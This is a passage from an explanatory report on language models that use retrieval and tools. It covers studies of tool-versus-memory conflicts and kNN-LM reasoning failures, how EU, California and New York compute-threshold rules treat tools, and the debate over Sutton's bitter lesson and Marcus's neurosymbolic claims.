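| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

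The answers differed on 39.9% of questions on average. (The paper's text gives 49.8%, which doesn't match its table.) When they differed, the tool was right two to three times as often as memory for the first three models, but memory was right more often for the other four. A calculator seldom gets a sum wrong, so these four models probably chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong input or misread the result. Requiring models always to trust their tools would therefore make some of them less accurate.

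Cheng, Pan and Amiri also asked each model to resolve the conflict between its two answers. They report that GPT-4o favoured the tool 41.7% of the time and memory 41.9%, and that the last three models in the table almost never favoured the tool. These percentages are hard to interpret because the study defines them as error rates on questions where exactly one answer was right, but for six of the seven models the two percentages add up exactly to the share of questions on which the two answers agreed. The study is better evidence of how often conflicts occur than of which source models follow. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025.

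Telling the models to watch for misinformation reduced the rate of conflict by at most 4.3 points. Giving them additional retrieved text reduced it by 2 to 20 points, but fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean more correct answers.

### Finding the pieces without combining them

kNN-LM, in which similar earlier contexts vote on the next word, shows what happens when a system retrieves information without a way to reason about it. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added this method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks.

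Each datastore improved text prediction in its own field. The general one lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74. Tasks such as judging whether a review is positive showed small, uneven gains. But on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Llama 2's score fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general datastore and to 13.5% with the textbook datastore. Scores on most other reasoning tests also fell slightly.

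The examples show why. One question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. Without retrieval, Llama 2 correctly named Don S. Davis. The retrieved neighbours all came from passages about *Stargate*, and they changed the answer to Michael Shanks. Another question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks for the total. The neighbours included sentences that ended with an unrelated number, such as the time needed to complete a set of tasks. They resembled the question only in that a number came next, and the system answered 10 instead of 11.

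Better retrieval would solve only part of this problem. Geng and colleagues built datastores that included the test questions and answers, so the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, but only from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

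This weakness comes more from kNN-LM's design than from retrieval in general, because its language model never receives the retrieved text as input. A model with both passages in its prompt can check which *Stargate* actor also appears in the *Twin Peaks* cast. A code interpreter can add up the instruments, but only after the model has identified what to count.

### Do experts need facts in their heads?

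Even a model that does all four jobs well might need a lot of knowledge in its weights. One argument is that expertise depends on facts already in mind, because nobody can search for a connection they don't suspect.

Suppose strong steel bolts on a bridge snap weeks after workers tightened them, under loads they should easily bear. An engineer who knows that steel can absorb hydrogen during plating and crack later as a result will ask how the supplier plated the bolts. A colleague who doesn't know this has the same search engine but no reason to look into plating. On this view, a model with all its facts in a datastore would be like the colleague, able to look up anything but with little idea what to look up.

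The argument is weaker when someone has already written the connection down. A search for bolts that snap weeks after tightening will probably return a page about hydrogen. The engineer also doesn't need to remember every detail, only that plating can weaken steel. A model might therefore store an outline of each field in its weights and keep the details outside them. Singh and colleagues compare this to how people tend to learn reasoning skills but rely on books and notes for facts, though they did not test the comparison.

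Search agents provide some support for both sides. In the LiveBrowseComp experiments, knowledge stored in the models' weights often guided their searches, but the models also followed clues to recent facts that were not in their training data. Even then, they needed background knowledge. To find a newly disclosed software vulnerability, for example, a model must have learned what a vulnerability is and what kind of organisation reports one.

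Comparing models of different sizes can't settle the question. Singh and colleagues found larger accuracy gains for larger models, which fits the argument, but larger models also read better, and that could equally explain the result. The small gains from retrieval on GPQA are just as ambiguous, and Engram's gains on reasoning tests may come from freeing layers for other work.

A more direct test would keep the facts of one field out of a model's weights, then compare that model with an ordinary one trained on the same text. Both would have to solve problems that require several facts from that field, using the same search tool. Zhao and colleagues came close to the first step with their large memory language model, but the model was small and their main tests measured factual accuracy. They also withheld only specific values, such as dates and names. The model could still learn general connections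 from the surrounding text, like the one between plating and cracked steel, and those matter most to the argument about expertise.

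## How should rules based on training compute treat tools?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. A search engine or code interpreter can make a finished model much more capable without adding to its training compute. In the EU, regulators can consider a model's tools even if its training compute is below the threshold. California and New York have no such rule, because they define the models they cover by training compute.

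### Why laws count training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU market. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, when its capabilities can't yet be measured. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute is practical to use because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which both affect capability, in one figure. The guidelines also acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy.

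| Law | Threshold (operations) | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports and, for large companies, a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California |

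Chinchilla's training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, so the EU's threshold for systemic risk equals roughly 17 such runs and the American thresholds about 170. The EU's lower figure of 10²³ comes from the guidelines, which are not legally binding, and applies only to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The 10²⁵ threshold is in the Act itself. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, left it unchanged, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

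Using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model creates a presumption that the developer can contest. The Commission lists expected tool use among the information a developer should provide when it argues that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Tools can therefore weaken a developer's case once its model has crossed the threshold.

California's threshold covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition. New York's governor signed this version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

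An earlier version of New York's law would also have covered some much smaller models. It included models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 version dropped this rule.

### What the EU counts as training

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission asks developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. A developer that generates private training data with another model must also count the compute used to produce that data, including samples it discards. By this logic, a developer that trains a model to search should count the compute used for the model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

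Developers don't have to count the compute used for tests, failed research experiments or training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the compute that went into a larger "parent" model used for distillation. A small model can therefore learn to use tools by imitating a large one, and the small model's total leaves out most of the compute behind that skill.

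The guidelines don't mention retrievers or datastores, but counting their compute would seldom matter. Embedding the 1.2 trillion tokens in Fang and colleagues' datastore took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.014% of the EU threshold. The guidelines allow estimates of training compute to be off by as much as 30%, which is far more than the datastore would add.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. In principle, that company becomes responsible for the result as a model provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will reach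 this level only in exceptional circumstances.

The one-third test makes sense for further training, since updating a larger model on the same amount of text takes proportionally more compute. It works badly for tools. The rule is meant to cover significant changes in a model's capabilities, and connecting a model to a code interpreter can cause such a change, but this involves no training, so it adds zero compute under the test.

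### A model that gains tools after training

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A year later, someone connects the model to a search engine and a code interpreter without changing its weights.

| Rule | Count before tools | Count after tools | Result |
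|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | Does not apply |
| EU one-third test, if another company adds the tools | 0 | 0 | The company is not the model's provider |
| EU designation | Not based on a count | Not based on a count | Possible |
| California and New York | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | Not a frontier model |

Compute used to run the model doesn't count toward the total either, unless the developer later uses the answers to train the model. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens of searching and reasoning, a billion answers take at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold.

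Training the model to use its tools would add compute, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training, plus two to generate the token. At that rate, the developer would have to train the model on about 1.25 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. The training run for Search-R1 involved at most about a billion. Under the one-third test, only operations that directly update this model's weights count, so an outside company could train it on five trillion tokens before becoming its provider.

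The European Commission can still bring the model under the rules for systemic risk by designating it, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, and the recital confirms that they include "the tools it has access to". The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, cites point (e) of the annex and says that tool use can be decisive.

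However, designation depends on the Commission noticing the model. A developer must notify the Commission when its model reaches the compute threshold, but has no duty to do so when adding a powerful tool to a model below the threshold. The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and by then customers may have been using the tool for months.

California's law has no procedure for designating an individual model. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation might then be needed. A company that adds tools to someone else's frontier model appears not to be covered by the law's duties, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations for training.

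The American laws don't cover some risks involving tools, even for models above the threshold. Both states exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This second exclusion would probably cover a model that only repeats a public web page, but it might not cover one that combines many pages into a workable plan for an attack, because the plan may not exist anywhere else.

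### Could a law convert tools into training compute?

One apparent solution is to work out how much training compute a tool is worth and add it to the total. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the same quantity as the compute multiplier. They applied it to published results on five kinds of improvement, including tool use and better prompts. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

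These estimates describe the models of 2023 and earlier. Fang and colleagues' more recent average for retrieval, 4.9, comes from a single exam.

Toolformer shows how much such estimates depend on the test. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-J, the model Toolformer is built on. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in mathematics, so a simple comparison implies that tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but it lost on factual questions, which implies they were worth less. Toolformer also narrowly won one of the mathematics tests with its tools switched off, and the same method would wrongly attribute a 20-fold gain to tools in that case.

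For questions about events after training, the gain has no upper limit, because no amount of earlier training could supply the answer.

If a legal compute count included a multiplier for retrieval, the same model could therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on the subject used to measure the multiplier. For Fang and colleagues' largest model, retrieval had a multiplier of 3.5 in science and mathematics subjects and 1.6 in the humanities. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the first multiplier gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold, and the second gives 6.4 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Both results assume that the multipliers stay the same at more than five times the compute of the largest model tested.

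A regulator also has to be able to check a legal count. Records of computer use can show how many operations a developer performed, but not how many it would have needed to train a hypothetical model without tools.

Multipliers could still help lawmakers choose a threshold. If tools and similar improvements often have the same effect as five times the training compute, a law aimed at models with the capabilities of a 10²⁶-operation model could set its threshold at 2 × 10²⁵. The lower threshold would allow for later improvements without requiring anyone to calculate a multiplier for each model, but the law would also cover more models that pose little risk.

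### Is training compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter. They accept that it measures risk imperfectly and argue that a threshold should be used only to identify models that deserve closer examination. Regulators would then use tests and risk assessments to decide what precautions a developer must take. Tools belong in this second stage, when evaluators can test a model with search and a code interpreter switched on.

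Models below the threshold never reach the second stage, which is the obvious weakness of Heim and Koessler's approach. The model in the worked example might become dangerous once it has tools, but its developer would not be required to run the tests that could reveal this. The approach therefore needs either a generous margin or another way to bring in individual models, such as the EU's power to designate them.

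Hooker (2024) is more critical of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers can improve a model's performance without more training. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using a risk index that combines compute with other measures. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that an index is harder to calculate and verify, and that regulators can also update a threshold based on compute alone.

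Experiments with tools support both sides, depending on what the law is meant to identify. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, models with more training compute still scored higher when all had the same datastore. A compute threshold can therefore be a reasonable guide to which models are the most advanced. This is close to the EU's purpose, since the Commission says the level of capability it looks for will rise as the best models improve.

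But the same experiments showed that a datastore could make a smaller model outperform a larger one that had no retrieval. Tools are a harder problem for a law aimed at a fixed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon. If better tools let models with less and less training compute provide that help, more of those models will fall below a fixed threshold every year. California's definition of catastrophic risk describes a fixed danger, because it refers to specific harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

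Training compute is also a less reliable guide to capability when one developer has invested heavily in tools and another has not, as MiroThinker suggests by outperforming the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Tests, company size and inference compute

Capability tests with tools enabled measure what regulators want to know. The EU Act already allows benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold, and the Commission is looking for other measures that small companies could use easily. But choosing the tools is difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and up to 99.9% in another, so the same model could pass or fail an 80% threshold depending on the harness. Regulators could require developers to use the strongest harness available, but a stronger one might appear the following month.

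A test can also come too late to replace a compute threshold. The EU requires developers to estimate their compute before a large training run begins, when there is no finished model to test. Tests are more useful for deciding what precautions a model needs, as Heim and Koessler propose, than for warning regulators that someone is about to train it.

Another option is to regulate developers by size, which would cover a large company whether it improved its models through training or through tools. California and New York place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if they have also trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

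The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, takes a similar approach. Its lower tier covers frontier model developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This spending includes fine-tuning, modifying and evaluating models, so work on tool use could count. But a company that spent that much on tools for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would not be covered.

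Dropping the compute condition would close this gap, but it could place duties on large companies whose models pose little risk. It would also miss small companies that build a capable system from someone else's open model. The only ways to reach them are to regulate the original developer or to look at the system itself.

Rules could count inference compute to cover systems that search and reason for a long time, but a system's total depends mostly on how many people use it. A popular recipe assistant could easily use more compute than a small group planning a cyberattack. A limit per task would avoid this problem, although users could split a task into smaller ones.

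Inference compute can also fall as a system becomes more capable. A short program can replace millions of tokens of written calculation, and Astra used roughly half as many tokens with its better harness on the games it solved with both harnesses. A rule based on inference compute would treat the less efficient system as more dangerous.

### New tools as a reason to reassess a model

A more practical approach is to leave the training compute count unchanged and reassess a model when it gains a significant new tool. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly does this. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives adding a new feature as an example. A code interpreter or unrestricted web access could qualify even if the weights stayed the same. Regulators would have to write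 criteria for which changes qualify.

California and New York already require a new transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model. Each large developer defines this term in its own published framework, so companies could differ on whether adding tools counts. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks throughout a model's life, and the AI Act Service Desk says this includes the model's use as an agent.

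These rules apply only to models that the law already covers. To reach the model in the worked example, a law would need a lower threshold for notification alone. A developer whose model exceeded, say, 10²⁴ operations would then tell the regulator when it added tools that let the model run code or act on the open web, and the regulator could decide whether to test it. This would catch more cases than relying on the Commission to notice a model, but it would also mean more paperwork for developers of harmless ones. The duty would not cover an outside company that adds tools to downloaded weights unless the law extended it to that company.

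The federal bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though better tools and training methods make models with less training compute more capable. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour training compute over tests with tools, because no one can know before a training run which tools people will later connect to the model.

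## Do retrieval and tools follow the bitter lesson or show a limit of scaling?

Rules based on training compute assume that more computation usually means a more capable model. Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computation in AI research, called the bitter lesson, and both sides of the dispute over tools cite him. Some see an agent that learns to search and run code as a clear case of the lesson. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of pure neural networks, sees the code interpreter as proof that networks need help from an older kind of AI.

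### What Sutton argued

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He argues that this is because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher has a roughly fixed amount of it during a single project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. This helps at first, but then the gains level off and the added rules make the program harder to scale. Eventually, a simpler program with far more computation outperforms it.

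Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. By search he means exploring possibilities, not fetching documents. A chess program tries each move, the replies to it, and the answers to those replies, then plays the move that leads to the best position. Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined about 200 million positions per second, and with more computation it could have looked further ahead. A retriever, by contrast, is finished once it has compared the query with every passage in its index,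 and more computation won't improve that lookup.

A research agent combines retrieval with search in Sutton's sense. When it tries to identify a museum from a list of clues, it retrieves documents with each query, and it searches by testing one candidate, rejecting it and moving on to the next.

Sutton objects to researchers building in their own ideas about how to think. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". His essay doesn't mention parameter counts, and his argument doesn't require knowledge to be in a network's weights, so moving capability out of the weights is compatible with the bitter lesson as long as the system doesn't depend on people to work out the answers in advance.

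### The case that tools follow the lesson

Tools give a system more ways to use computation to improve accuracy. It can check another candidate answer with a search engine or test a guess on thousands of cases with an interpreter. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model when to do these things. Search-R1, for example, learned which queries to send this way, without hand-written rules.

Sutton himself described agents of this kind in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay he wrote with David Silver of DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton and Silver want agents to learn from the results of their own actions, which include calling other software, running code and observing what happens.

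The engineer Marc Brooker (2025) similarly argues that Sutton doesn't seem to consider writing and running code inferior to doing the same task with a lot of linear algebra. In his view, programming tools encode what computer science has learned about the world, not how people think. He allows that SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, may be an exception, because the rules of thumb that guide them could count as human ideas about thinking.

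Coding agents provide a practical example. In a typical retrieval pipeline, an engineer decides how to split the files, which embedder to use and how many passages to give the model. An agent can instead run ordinary text searches itself and read whatever seems relevant. *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025) describes an engineer at Cline, a coding-agent company, who had built a popular retrieval project but came to oppose embedding search for code. He argues that code is structured enough for an agent to explore directly. Boris Cherny of Anthropic has said that early versions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used a local vector database, and that search by the agent worked better.

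Cherny's account doesn't show that embedding search is unsuitable for every coding agent, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) points out in its summary of a talk about this change. In that talk, *RAG is dead, right??*, Rogut (2026) cited a measurement by Cursor, another maker of coding tools, in which embedding search improved answer accuracy by an average of 12.5%. Rogut describes embeddings as cached compute, because the system processes the files once and then uses fewer tokens on each request. *Is RAG dead?* adds that the case against retrieval applies only to simple vector search for coding agents.

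Anthropic's switch from an embedder to text search fits the bitter lesson in that control of the search became more general. A trained model now makes decisions that an engineer used to fix in advance, and it can make them differently for each task. The tools alone are an odd fit, because the switch replaced a trained network with a hand-written program of a kind that has existed for decades. An agent that could choose between text search and an embedding index would fit the lesson at least as well.

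### Does a datastore just contain what people discovered?

If human text in a datastore breaks the bitter lesson, then human text in a training run does too. Sutton warned against building systems that contain what people have discovered, and a datastore of Wikipedia articles seems to fit that description. But pretraining also depends on human writing, and Fang and colleagues used the same text to train their models and to fill much of their datastore.

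*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay from the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the text that a language model learns from. The essay compares choosing training data to improve benchmark scores with the older practice of writing rules by hand, the difference being that developers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of the pattern itself.

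A network can learn a general method, such as addition, from examples in its training text, whereas a datastore only returns the pages people put into it. Better retrievers and longer searches make more of those pages useful, but they don't add new ones. Retrieval alone is therefore a weaker example of the bitter lesson than pretraining. An agent that runs experiments and records the results would be a stronger one, because it could add to its own datastore.

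Another argument for using human knowledge is that it saves computation. Rigby, in *The Bitter Lesson's Btter Lessons (opinion piece)*, summarises an essay that estimates that human intelligence took 10⁵⁰ operations to evolve, compared with about 10²⁶ for training a language model. The first number is extremely rough. But if it is even remotely right, a system that ignored everything people have written would need an enormous amount of computation to rediscover a great deal of it.

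### Hand-built calculators and hand-picked tools

The multiplication routine in a Python interpreter is human knowledge written directly into code. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the writer Michael Nielsen observes that nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators or operating systems. He thinks that dismissing these as not AI problems only avoids the difficulty by definition. He also cites the factoring of large numbers into primes, where better algorithms designed by people have contributed far more than faster computers.

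However, Sutton's explanation for why building in human knowledge fails doesn't apply well to multiplication. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so any simple description researchers build in will leave something out, and progress will eventually stall. But the rules of multiplication are complete, so a learned routine can't be more accurate than one that follows them exactly.

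Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than his summary suggests. Nielsen points out that Deep Blue used about 8,000 features to evaluate positions, many based on expert knowledge. One was a special rule for how much a rook is worth when a pawn in front of it might capture something, and Deep Blue's developers considered it critical in one of the games against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that a program that learned entirely by playing itself would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Such programs did win later, but Sutton writes only "ultimately", so a researcher can't tell from his essay whether to expect this in five years or fifty.

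In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Breunig gives a more recent example. Leela is a chess program that learned by playing itself, starting with only the rules. The developers of Stockfish, a more conventional program, borrowed this technique to train a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest and put it inside their hand-designed search. Stockfish has been the strongest chess program since 2020, and it can run on a phone.

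Stockfish relies on the two methods Sutton recommends, learning to judge positions and search to look ahead, even though Breunig presents it as an exception to the bitter lesson. It is clearer evidence against making the network as large as possible, because it plays better with a small network and more search. Similarly, a small language model with an interpreter can do better than a larger model without one.

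People also choose the tools and design the training that teaches models to use them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If every new field needs its own environment, progress depends on how many environments people can build, which is the kind of bottleneck Sutton warns about. This objection would weaken if agents learned to make their own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did in one ARC-AGI-3 experiment.

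### Sutton on language models

Sutton sees large language models as only partly supporting his argument. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he said that they are clearly a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of researchers relying too heavily on human knowledge. He also called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

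In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton described language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but the internet is finite and will eventually limit them. He also said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle, but he thinks that in practice researchers who value it tend to neglect learning.

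His main complaint in both interviews is that a language model's weights stop changing when people start using it. He and Javed, his former student and now co-founder, base this on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for instance, has to learn the habits of particular clients.

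Supporters of retrieval start from much the same problem and propose looking up whatever the model doesn't know. Sutton instead proposes continual learning, which he told Patel would put new information into the weights rather than the context. A page of notes can record that a client prefers short reports, but storing the notes doesn't train the model. Javed accepts that some information can stay in the context, but he argues that the weights still have to change.

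Sutton is sceptical of combining networks with hand-written symbols. He told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in an article that Scientific American republished as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* This may seem to conflict with his support for agents that run code. One way to reconcile the two is to count the interpreter as part of the agent's environment, although nobody asks him about code interpreters in either interview or in the article.

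### The argument for a limit

People who believe that tools reveal a limit of scaling can set out their argument like this:

1. There are more rare facts than any affordable number of parameters can hold.
2. A network makes mistakes when it carries out long, exact calculations without a tool.
3. Useful AI systems need rare facts and long, exact calculations.
4. Further progress therefore needs components other than parameters.

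The claim that scaling cannot supply facts is too strong for public knowledge. At the measured capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, a large model could store a great deal of it, though only with a lot of training. The claim is much better supported for private documents and events after training, because those facts were not in the model's training data.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the problem with calculation. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to solve the puzzle without code, and the models broke down at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time and corrected no mistakes would finish eight discs 77% of the time but almost never finish 15, which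 take 32,767 moves. Another group found that models did much better when they could write a program.

But a more accurate model can complete a longer calculation, and Claude Opus 5 got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. Calculation in text therefore has no fixed limit, although it is wasteful for long problems.

The third premise is true of many jobs but not of all progress, since a model can become better at writing or at following an argument without new facts or long calculations. The conclusion is reasonable if it means that fixed parameters are not enough for every task, but it leaves open which components to add. They could be text datastores and interpreters, but Sutton would accept much of the argument and conclude instead that the parameters should keep changing.

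### Marcus and the neurosymbolic reading

Symbolic AI represents knowledge explicitly, in rules, logical statements or computer code. Neurosymbolic AI combines it with neural networks, an approach Marcus has advocated for decades. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argued that AI companies had adopted this approach without admitting it. A Python interpreter is a symbolic system, and models such as OpenAI's o3 do better on many tasks when they can use one. Marcus contrasts this with a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that recent progress had come from absorbing data, "not from people putting programs inside".

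Marcus's main evidence was a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4. It showed that scores on Humanity's Last Exam without tools seemed to level off well below the maximum as compute increased, while tools raised scores greatly.

Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) argues that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. It cites leaked source code that includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it nested if-then rules. In a post on X, Marcus also said that tool use and symbolic harnesses in general vindicate what he wrote in 2022.

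His classification is correct under a common definition. He quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, who counts any combination of a language model and a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. But Chollet also applies the label to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which Sutton regards as a triumph of simple, general principles. A system can apparently be neurosymbolic and still follow the bitter lesson, so we can't tell from the label whether scaling made it work.

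Some replies to Marcus concern timing. A post collected by Backlist points out that language models have used tools since at least WebGPT in 2021. An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called Marcus's essay a surrender and wrote that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for him, AI companies have been winning this way since 2022. Another commenter defended Marcus, saying that leading researchers had dismissed the need for symbolic methods. The dates don't contradict that defense, but they weaken Marcus's suggestion that companies turned to tools in desperation as scaling slowed.

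The Grok 4 chart looks less convincing than it did in 2025. Marcus himself noted that the units on its horizontal axis were unclear. Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 60.9% on the exam without tools, so scores without tools did not stay flat. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

The leaked code doesn't show why Claude Code works well either. Most large programs contain many if-then rules, and Marcus reports no test of what Claude Code's rules contribute. Such a test would have to run the same model with and without the rules, then run models of different strengths in the same harness.

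His account also leaves out that language models had to improve before symbolic tools were useful to them. Programmers had interpreters long before they had models that could write good code. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense as logical statements, now contains more than 25 million of them. In 2023, Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, reported that GPT-3's attempts to write in Cyc's language looked impressive at first but contained serious errors, such as treating a date as the thing that touched an object. Cyc was available, but GPT-3 could not write its language well enough to use it. Later models write far better code, and much of that improvement came from training.

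Cyc's developers wrote down the knowledge themselves, while the developers of an interpreter provide only a language in which a model writes its own programs. Sutton's criticism applies much more to the first kind of work than to the second.

Marcus is more cautious about the future than his headlines suggest. He writes that attaching an interpreter to a language model is valuable but may not lead to human-level AI, and that models still write faulty code for unfamiliar problems. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point, not a panacea.

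### Inefficient or finished?

Much of the evidence for hybrid systems concerns efficiency. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, estimates that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to answer questions about the positions of objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. Her system, which uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, needs 70,000 for the same accuracy. With 7,000, it still reaches 92%. Marcus cites a hybrid, built for one specific purpose, that used nearly 100 times less energy than the system it was compared with.

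Such results show that using a network alone can be a wasteful way to do a task, but not that a larger or better-trained network would stop improving. That conclusion needs different evidence, as the table shows.

| Premise | Are parameters alone inefficient for this? | Has scaling stopped working? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts take up many parameters | Yes, for storing facts | Not shown |
| Long calculations in text take many tokens and invite mistakes | Yes, for exact calculation | Not shown |
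| The same model scores higher with tools | Yes, if the tools take less compute than an equal gain from training | Not shown |
| Models with the same tools stop improving as training compute grows | Not shown | Yes, for the tasks tested |

Only the last premise, if true, would mean that scaling had stopped improving models. Fang and colleagues' results contradict it within the range they tested, since MMLU scores kept rising with training compute when every model had the same datastore.

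In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". Tools are good evidence against it if it means that parameters should do everything. But the ICLR essay doubts that many language researchers seriously believe scale is all they need, and Sutton said in 2026 that his lesson leaves room for sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation.

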